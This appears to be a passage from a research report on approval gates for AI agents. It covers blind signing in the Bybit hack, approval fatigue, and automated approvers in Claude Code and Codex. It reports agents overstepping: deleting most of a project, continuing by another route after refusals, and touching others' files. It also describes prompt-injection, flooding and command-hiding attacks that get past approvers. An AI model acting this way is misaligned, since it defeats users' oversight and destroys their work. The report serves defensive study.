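| Microsoft's action-bound approval | One exact action | Nobody on the approver's behalf | The program using the toolkit |
| AP2, user present | One exact purchase | The user, or a provider the merchant trusts | A trusted surface |
| AP2, user absent | Limits on a purchase | The user or a provider signs the limits, and the agent signs the purchase | A trusted surface |
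| CIBA with added details | The details in the request | Nobody on the approver's behalf | The program requesting approval |

A provider's signature in AP2 is weaker evidence than the user's own, because it shows only that the provider vouches for the approval. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft posted with the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes a common receipt for the stronger kind of evidence. The receipt would contain a person's signature over one exact action, and others could use it outside the systems of the company running the agent.

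### Signing what nobody could read

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, after three executives had signed the transaction. The loss equaled more than half of the industry's total losses to hacks in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). No AI agent took part, but Bybit had most of the safeguards a careful designer would want: several approvers, hardware wallets and signatures over an exact transaction.

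The Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, draws on an interview with Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive. Bybit kept ether, a cryptocurrency, in an account managed with software from a company called Safe. Hackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, had compromised a Safe developer's computer and planted code that manipulated transactions. Zhou followed a link to approve what looked like a routine transfer between company accounts. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer called to tell him that all the ether in the account was gone.

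Zhou said every signer saw a false screen that "showed the correct address", according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. CertiK explains that while the screen displayed a legitimate transfer, Safe's software sent different data to the signers' Ledger hardware wallets. The real transaction replaced the program that controlled the account with one written by the hackers.

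The hardware wallets could have exposed the difference, but they did not show the executives the full meaning of what they were signing, a problem the industry calls blind signing. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), an outside analysis by a security company, attributes the hack to two critical causes, blind signing and malware on the signers' own devices that altered the display. Two days later, however, Bybit (2025) reported that investigators had found no sign of a breach in its own infrastructure and had traced the attack to Safe.

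The executives could have done more to check what they were approving. Fierman, an expert interviewed by Communications of the ACM, says they approved without verifying the full details on the hardware device. Trail of Bits recommended that signers run a separate program on another computer and compare its digest, character by character, with the one on the hardware wallet. Six months later, in *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), Trail of Bits called such checks across several machines an "impossible security burden" and urged developers to support EIP-7730, a standard for readable signing requests.

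The signatures at Bybit were bound to the transaction that took the money, but the extra signers added little protection because they all relied on the same false display. An agent's approval gate should therefore not request approval for any action it cannot describe in words the approver understands. A change in who controls an account also needs different treatment from a transfer. Trail of Bits advised disabling the feature that let a signature replace the account's controlling program, and suggested a delay before money could move.

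### Showing the result of several steps

A card can describe an action accurately and still omit the reason to refuse it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example that could happen at the furniture firm. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and ask to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent may send email, and the file name is ordinary. A trusted card would show these details correctly. Surapani and colleagues count limiting the combined effect of an agent's actions among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

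Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that connects the pending action to earlier steps. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons is a statement that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that approval would send it to the auditor. The approver can open the recorded events behind the statement. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the approver still has to compare the action with the restriction.

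The statement comes from a trusted recorder that logs what the agent does and ignores its own account. Whenever the agent creates a file, the recorder assumes that the file may contain something from everything that went into it. If the agent makes a file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, and L(z) is the set of sources behind z, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The recorder links report.csv to the raw rows even if the agent copied only a few of them. This can raise false alarms, but it keeps a sensitive source from being left out of the record. When the record has a gap, the system reports the result as unknown.

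The researchers tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, divided equally among four interfaces. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
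| Exact details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The first two rows come closest here to testing the trusted card with people, and they show a far smaller improvement than the simulations do. The comparison was a hard test for the card, though, because neither interface showed the user's restriction, and an approver could recognize two-thirds of the unsafe requests only by relating them to earlier steps.

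Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak because only 20 people used each interface. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower when the consequence was stated than with the log (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. The study also didn't reproduce an ordinary working day, in which nearly every request is legitimate.

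The same record can block some actions before they reach a person. Hossain and colleagues ran two small open-weight models on tasks containing planted instructions. With the block, the number of runs in which unauthorized actions went through fell from 110 to 13 of 240, and the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 214 to 206 of 240. When parts of the record were missing, blocking every unknown result meant that only 77% of legitimate tasks were completed. The researchers suggest sending those cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

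An approver who relies on the stated consequence also relies on the recorder's accuracy. If the recorder missed the step where the agent copied the raw rows, the screen might link report.csv only to the totals, and the manager would have little reason to open the log. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice when the statement is wrong.

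## Approval fatigue and rubber-stamping

Even if a gate shows the finance manager an accurate card and ties her signature to one exact payment, she can still approve the fraudster's account number without reading it. Rubber-stamping means approving a request without judging it. One cause is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests. A designer needs to know the cause, because sending fewer requests may help a manager who is tired, but not one who can't understand the requests or isn't free to refuse them.

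### One dangerous command in a routine session

The most direct evidence comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about its coding agent. Claude Code had previously asked users by default to approve individual commands. Anthropic announced that an automated check would now make most of these decisions on most subscription plans, and published an experiment comparing the check with people.

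Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behavior the vendor was recording. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine permission request. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

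The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate stayed level however long the session lasted. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and would have allowed six that testers blocked.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer commenting on the announcement, accepts that people cannot safely approve one action after another all day. He also points out that the check missed 11% of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its resistance to prompt injection.

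With so many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction. It is less clear how well the figure describes other people at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose and may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could be damaged, whereas the owner of a live customer database has more reason to check. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

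Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have clicked through them quickly from the start. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers or the check refused, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The company also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was announcing a product that interrupts customers less.

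These limits make the exact figure uncertain, but they alone are unlikely to explain a 75-point gap. The figure for early requests may be the most important, because testers who had only recently started still approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Fatigue might explain why the blocking rate fell from 17% to 5%, but not why it was only 17% to begin with.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

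Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns off permission checks.

The 97% approval rate depends mostly on what the agent asks for, so it doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. Reviewers who give very different levels of protection can have nearly the same approval rate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the dangerous requests and approved all the safe ones would approve 99.9%, and one who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%.

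The refusals are no easier to interpret. A user who rejects 30 of the 1,000 requests may have caught all ten dangerous ones, or may have caught none and changed their mind about 30 harmless ones. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous, as the researchers did in the following experiments.

| Experiment | Bad requests each person saw | Bad requests stopped | Good requests approved |
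|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's coding testers | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan's simulated day, every action judged | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| Hossain and colleagues' office tasks, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues' office tasks, consequence stated | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 85.8% |

In the second row, Yan's participants approved about 73% of the requests they saw but could plainly tell many of the bad ones from the good, so people can approve most requests and still be judging them.

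The table also suggests that people catch fewer bad requests when bad requests are rare. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, including the tasks, the participants and how obvious the harm was. But someone who has approved 200 safe requests in a row has less reason to read the next one than someone who has just refused two. Real approval queues are much more like the first row than the others.

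Anthropic takes the contrast between plans and single actions as a sign that people think harder about plans. This is plausible because a plan is written in ordinary language and describes something the user cares about. However, a user may reject a plan just to have it improved. The 39% therefore shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

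The figures on settings are stronger evidence that people are avoiding individual decisions. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking them. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules allowing programs such as Python. Such a rule is almost as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with these rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

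Users can reasonably switch off approval checks when an agent works in a disposable copy of a project, where its mistakes do little harm. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites usage records showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong. That kind of supervision can catch a bad approach to a programming task, but it can't stop a payment that leaves the bank in a second.

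### Why people approve without judging

A survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may still approve its actions without looking closely. Of the 203 developers surveyed, all of whom used coding agents, about half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a privileged command or connecting to an outside service, without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The answers were self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

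The number of requests is the most familiar explanation. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said there was no way to go through all the requests. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent, which was to be faster.

Some people respond to the volume of approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that would let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the cases, and in 80 of those the actions had gone ahead under automatic approval. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent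 later deleted 90% of the project. The reports cannot show how often automatic approval ends badly, because people don't post about uneventful sessions.

Some requests pose a separate problem because even a rested approver can't judge them. Zhong and colleagues found such requests in 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. In another example, when OpenAI's Codex tried to replace one word in one file, the user saw a long string of shell commands and an option never to be asked again about the command that edits files.

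Hossain and colleagues measured this lack of understanding. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the agent's action answered 57% of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 82% of those who saw the action's exact details, the user's restriction and the consequence. This may help explain the early failures in Anthropic's experiment. A person had to read the planted commands and know what they did to see the danger, although the company calls the commands clearly dangerous.

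Habit is hard to separate from fatigue, but rest should not fix it, because an approver who has learned that requests are always harmless will still believe it the next day. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of the respondents who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar things and stopped caring. Nearly half of respondents said they read requests carefully, but these are self-reports, and Anthropic's testers might well have said the same about themselves.

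Trust in a machine can lead reviewers to rubber-stamp its output even when they haven't faced hundreds of requests. In the mammogram study that EDPS cites, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

People also miss deception by an agent they have asked for help. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate with help from an assistant manipulated by a hidden note in a résumé. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. Technical experts sometimes did worse than others, apparently because they focused on how the agent worked and paid less attention to its output. Most participants were not deciding whether to release a held action, so the figure measures trust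 more than rubber-stamping. But it suggests that a reviewer who starts from the agent's account is unlikely to find a lie in it.

The evidence on time pressure is thinner. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it. Another often approved requests because they were rushing to finish. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes skipped the agent's explanation of its reasoning, but that question combined lack of time with fatigue and too much information. Deadlines very likely make approvers less careful, though these answers can't show by how much.

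Loss of skill develops over months or years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that relying on automation erodes the abilities a supervisor needs, including critical thinking, the habit of looking for evidence and a current sense of what the system is doing. In their view, the longer people use agents, the harder it becomes to oversee them well. Much of the research they draw on concerns chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation, so it shows that the danger is plausible but not how fast it affects people who approve agents' actions.

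In a 2025 study led by Krzysztof Budzyń, doctors at four Polish centers found precancerous growths less often in colonoscopies done without AI after they had begun using AI to help find them. They found at least one growth in 28.4% of these unassisted examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so something else that changed over the same months may explain the drop. An approver who no longer reconciles any invoices by hand could lose skill in the same way, and nobody would find out until the agent made a mistake.

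Finally, some approvers know that a request is bad but approve it because they cannot realistically refuse. The Polish employment advisers and the Robodebt staff described earlier were in this position. A refusal can also have no effect for technical reasons. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route was consistent with the refusals. After a few such experiences, an approver may conclude that refusing is a waste of effort.

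Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. For example, if a finance manager refuses a payment to an unfamiliar account, the approval gate should hold any later attempt to pay that account, whatever invoice number or reference the agent gives.

### Sending fewer requests

Reducing the number of requests is the obvious remedy for fatigue, and it also saves reading time. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to ask how far a designer should go. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of requests and then gets steadily worse:

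r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, n is the number of requests already answered, and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, a reviewer who has answered 45 requests catches 60% of dangerous actions. The value of r never falls below 20%.

Turan applied this model to 125 actions of coding agents, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. A model scored the risk of each action, and the gate sent every action above a threshold to the reviewer. The safest policy sent 64% to 72% of the actions, depending on the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, that policy let through 42% of the dangerous actions, compared with 57% when the gate sent everything.

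Turan says the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The size of the benefit also depends on how good a fresh reviewer is. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in their sessions. A gate that sends a poor reviewer fewer requests will release more actions unread for little benefit.

In tests with people, Yan's standing rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but they also let through more oversteps. Participants spent an average of 129 seconds in total when they wrote rules and 142 seconds when they judged everything, a difference that could be due to chance. Any time saved should grow over a longer period, since people write the rules only once.

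A system could instead learn which requests to stop sending by proposing narrow rules from experience, as Yan suggests. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because the user may only have been tired or in a hurry. The system could therefore count only approvals that there is some reason to trust. It could propose a rule for a supplier after the manager has checked three payments against the supplier file, for example, but not after she has clicked "approve" three times in ten seconds. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train future models on careless approvals, the models may learn to behave in ways that no attentive person would have accepted.

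Zhong and colleagues replace most approval requests for work on files with one review at the end. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo its own mistakes. YoloFS still requests approval at the time for actions that cannot be undone, such as reading a secret key.

In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still accept or reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as with an ordinary setup and needed the user less. These tests do not show how well a person would read a long list of changes at the end of the day. The method also doesn't work for payments or emails, which take effect elsewhere as soon as they are sent.

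### Asking about plans and writing clearer requests

Approving a plan moves the decision to a point where people seem more willing to object. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, found that they already begin overseeing an agent while configuring it and planning the work. The danger is that they stop overseeing it after that. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. As with the week's invoices, the dangerous detail may appear only after the manager has approved the plan.

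Confirming some steps along the way is a compromise. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred it to a single confirmation at the end, since an early mistake could spoil all the later steps. That preference doesn't show that the method protects against mistakes. Participants in all three of Yan's groups felt that they had a high degree of control, including the group that blocked the fewest oversteps. A firm will learn more about whether its approvers are catching anything by planting test items than by asking them.

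Clearer requests have the best experimental support of any remedy here, at least where the problem is lack of information. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the most detailed screen cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but it also roughly doubled the time per decision and raised participants' workload ratings from 27 to 43 out of 100. The experiment lasted only about 20 minutes. Over 200 decisions, a screen that takes this much effort could itself cause fatigue, so it makes most sense for the few requests that justify the effort.

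In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without close review. People who inspect diffs may already be more careful, so the survey can't show that inspecting diffs caused the difference.

### Rotation, delays and reasons

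Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that employers rotate reviewers to protect their attention, train them to recognize fatigue, and give them regular practice in the underlying work. Developers could add deliberate obstacles at important moments to make the approver stop and think. These proposals are based on research into other kinds of work, and none of the experiments on agent approvals described above tested rotation, a forced delay or a required reason.

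Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit of rotating reviewers. If a fresh reviewer always performs like a tester early in a session, and a tired one like a tester after 50 requests, replacing the tired reviewer would raise the share of dangerous commands caught from 5% to 17%. About five out of six would still get through. The firm would also have to enroll and train more approvers, each with a device that a thief could steal. Rotation therefore seems worthwhile only when reviewers start out well and then decline.

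A forced delay keeps the "approve" button inactive for a set time. With a 30-second delay, 100 requests take at least 50 minutes, but the approver could spend that time reading email instead of reviewing the requests. Some evidence for delays comes from a related setting. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including a wait before the advice appeared and a requirement to decide first without it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the advice. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, which suggests that users would try to turn them off.

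How the approver uses the pause probably matters more than how long it lasts. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in an agent, presumably because the warnings made users feel protected. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and made the facts easy to verify. For a payment to a new account, the gate could open the supplier file beside the card instead of showing a countdown.

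Asking for a reason has a similar weakness, because an approver who must fill in a text box 100 times a day will soon type "ok" or paste yesterday's answer. It is better to ask a question whose answer the gate can check and the approver can find only by looking it up. For example, the finance manager might have to enter the last four digits of the merchant's account number from the supplier file, without first seeing the number on the card. If her digits differ from those in the held payment, the gate refuses the payment. This check would have stopped the timber fraud even if she had suspected nothing. It takes perhaps 20 seconds, so it is practical for a handful of large payments but too slow for every catalog edit.

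Warning people about the danger is easy, but it seems to achieve little on its own. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long the developers had used agents. Knowing about incidents clearly does not ensure that people review actions closely, though it probably does not make them careless either.

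The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the bias has technical, psychological and social causes and arises at the organization using the system, but the duty to promote awareness falls on the provider. The provider can put a notice on the screen, but it cannot reduce a reviewer's caseload. Firsthand experience may work better than a notice. After Li and colleagues showed participants the attacks they had just been through, over 90% of those who recognized the risk said they would be more cautious. The researchers did not report whether this caution lasted.

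### Flooding the approver

An attacker can cause fatigue on purpose through flooding, in which a compromised agent sends so many requests that the reviewer eventually approves a harmful one. In Turan's model, the attacker places one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. If the gate sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the reviewer has answered about 44 requests when the malicious one arrives and, with a capacity of 25, misses it about 40% of the time. If the gate sends only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh, and the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. A more selective gate therefore also makes flooding harder.

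The other defense is to limit requests directly. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven of the software packages they examined, and none of them limited the number of approval requests within a single run. Their own gate, ASU, allows one pending request per session and three per user, merges identical requests, and accepts at most six calls a minute. It locks the agent out after three refusals.

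They tested these limits against their simulated approver who sometimes overlooks a difference. Flooding succeeded every time without the limits, and still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with them. Tying each approval to an exact action did not help, because the approver had approved the harmful action. As with their other simulations, these results are not estimates for real people.

Simple arithmetic shows why limits help less than one might hope. Suppose that an approver overlooks a wrong recipient one time in five, and that the gate locks the agent out after three refusals. The agent has three chances, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

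1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

An approver as careless as Anthropic's testers would usually approve the first attempt, so limiting further attempts would hardly matter. If the gate locked the agent out after one refusal, the attacker's chance of getting past the more careful approver would fall to 20%, but an honest agent would also lose access after one mistake.

The firm can set the limit according to why the approver refused. The agent could be free to try again after a refusal over a wrong invoice number, but a refusal over an unknown account could stop all payments to new accounts until someone other than the approver investigates. The firm should also give each agent its own share of the queue. If all the manager's agents share a limit of three pending requests, one compromised agent with three sessions could fill every place and delay the other agents' work, including a payment due that day.

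## Letting a second model approve instead of a person

If people approve most of the dangerous requests they see, a firm may do better to let a second model judge the requests instead. Two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, already offer automated approvers, called auto mode and Auto-review respectively. Both depart from the rule that a model may turn "allow" into "ask" but never "ask" into "allow", because they can approve requests that would otherwise go to a person. Whether that is wise depends on how well the model judges and how carefully the person would have read the request.

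### How auto mode decides

Many of the agent's actions never reach the automated approver. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, deny it or require Claude Code to ask the user. It then allows most reads, and edits to most files in the working folder. The remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, go to the approver, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. Auto mode also suspends any rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because those commands would otherwise skip the check.

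The approver receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that the agent's explanations could talk the approver into a bad decision, and that planted text usually arrives in tool results. Suppose a file contains an instruction to upload the user's passwords to an outside address. The approver never reads the file, but it can still tell that the user didn't ask for the upload.

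The check has a fast first stage that answers yes or no and blocks when in doubt, and a second stage that reasons about anything the first one flags before deciding. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from about 7% to 17% on 52 recorded cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but misread something the user had said as permission. For example, asking the agent to clean up a proposed code change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

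By default, auto mode blocks sending sensitive data to outsiders, changing production systems, mass-deleting cloud storage and merging code that no human has approved. A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, a user who says "you can force-push" must also name the branch to be overwritten. An order such as "wait until I review" counts as a reason to block, but Anthropic warns that compaction can remove it, which is apparently how Summer Yue lost her emails. A deny rule is safer because it blocks the action before the approver is consulted.

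When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and approving one of those requests turns auto mode on again. These requests therefore come from an agent that the approving model has repeatedly stopped. Knowing this might make people more careful, but Anthropic's experiment with testers can't show whether it does, because the dangerous commands were hidden among routine requests. If nobody is available to ask, the blocked action stays blocked and the agent continues.

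### Auto-review in Codex

Auto-review relies more on a sandbox. Codex can edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands there without approval, and only a request to go beyond those limits needs review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

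The table compares auto mode with Auto-review as described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the product's documentation.

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What needs review | Most shell commands, network requests and changes outside the working folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits |
| What the approver receives | The user's messages, tool calls and standing project instructions | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results |
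| Whether it can look things up | No, though Claude Code supplies some facts, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work | Yes, with read-only checks |
| When it stops trying | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| What happens then | Claude Code asks the user | Codex ends the agent's current turn |

The Codex reviewer sees tool results, while Claude Code's approver does not. If an agent asks to cancel job 4471, the Codex reviewer can find the job's owner in an earlier listing, but it also reads any text planted there. Trębacz and colleagues report that testing at OpenAI found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the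 sandbox.

### Flagged sessions and outside attacks

In addition to the tester experiment, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in May and June 2026, using Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. It included only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

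These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags as well as on how often harm occurs. If both modes had the same number of sessions, and 63 sessions in each contained serious harm, the modes would be equally safe. But if the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if long unattended sessions set off more false alarms. Flagging could also bias the comparison against auto mode. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

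Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may also have had different skills or given their agents different work. Even under "manual approval", a person may not have read the harmful request, since many users had written rules that let some commands run without asking them. The comparison gives some reason to think auto mode did not make ordinary use more dangerous, but it cannot show that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half.

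Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the approver, mainly by giving it more facts about the systems it was protecting. The miss rate over all the attacks, including those Anthropic had studied, fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of this set too, the new one missed nearly 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

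A test of prompt injection provides less evidence about the approver, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. Trajectory Labs, also working for Anthropic, ran 72 planted-text scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks switched off. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

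### Limits the user never stated

An independent test found much higher miss rates when the user's request was vague. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but an agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the automated approver approved the deletion.

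The three approvers let through 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the answer key. The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits of each request, for example that the agent could delete only files owned by Alex in the development area, and had the approvers judge the same actions again. They also repeated the judgments on the original requests, so the results in the first column below differ slightly from those of the first run.

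| Product | Forbidden actions approved, vague request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, vague request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against the action appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. It seems harsh to call these misses errors of judgment, since no approver except the person who made the request would have known the rule. That knowledge is a real advantage of asking that person. The benchmark deliberately leaves such limits unstated, so its miss rates should not be read as rates for ordinary work.

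Stronger models did not reliably help, but clearer requests did, and they also changed what the agents attempted. When the three agents repeated every task with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

Codex's remaining errors had a different cause. In one run with the limits stated, its reviewer rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorized but still approved 16 of those 76, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. A gate that requires authorization should reject actions that lack it, even when the risk is low.

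### Harm hidden inside a command

An automated approver that reads only the text of a command can miss what the command will do, just as a person shown only "python3 setup.py" can. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a routine instruction to remove old build files and rebuild a program. A separate file in the project determines whether it removes temporary files or the source code. Willison worries about a similar attack, in which the instructions for a software package tell the agent to fetch files with a tool that actually steals data.

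The researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for would secretly delete or overwrite a file. The harm occurred in 71.6% of tasks without an approval step and in 62.7% with auto mode. They replaced auto mode's approver with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows a model what changed. If the model objects, Caper restores the copy. The harm occurred in 6.9% of tasks with Caper, which blocked only 2% of matching tasks whose tools were harmless. These tests used a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the approver in both systems, so auto mode might do better with its usual Claude models.

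Like YoloFS, Caper suits commands that change local files but not payments.

### What a person adds to the check

A cautious firm might want both, so that a command runs only if the automated approver and a person each approve it. Anthropic's tester experiment shows how much the person would have added there. The automated approver blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Together they would have blocked

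(937 + 6) / 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

compared with 89.0% for the automated approver alone.

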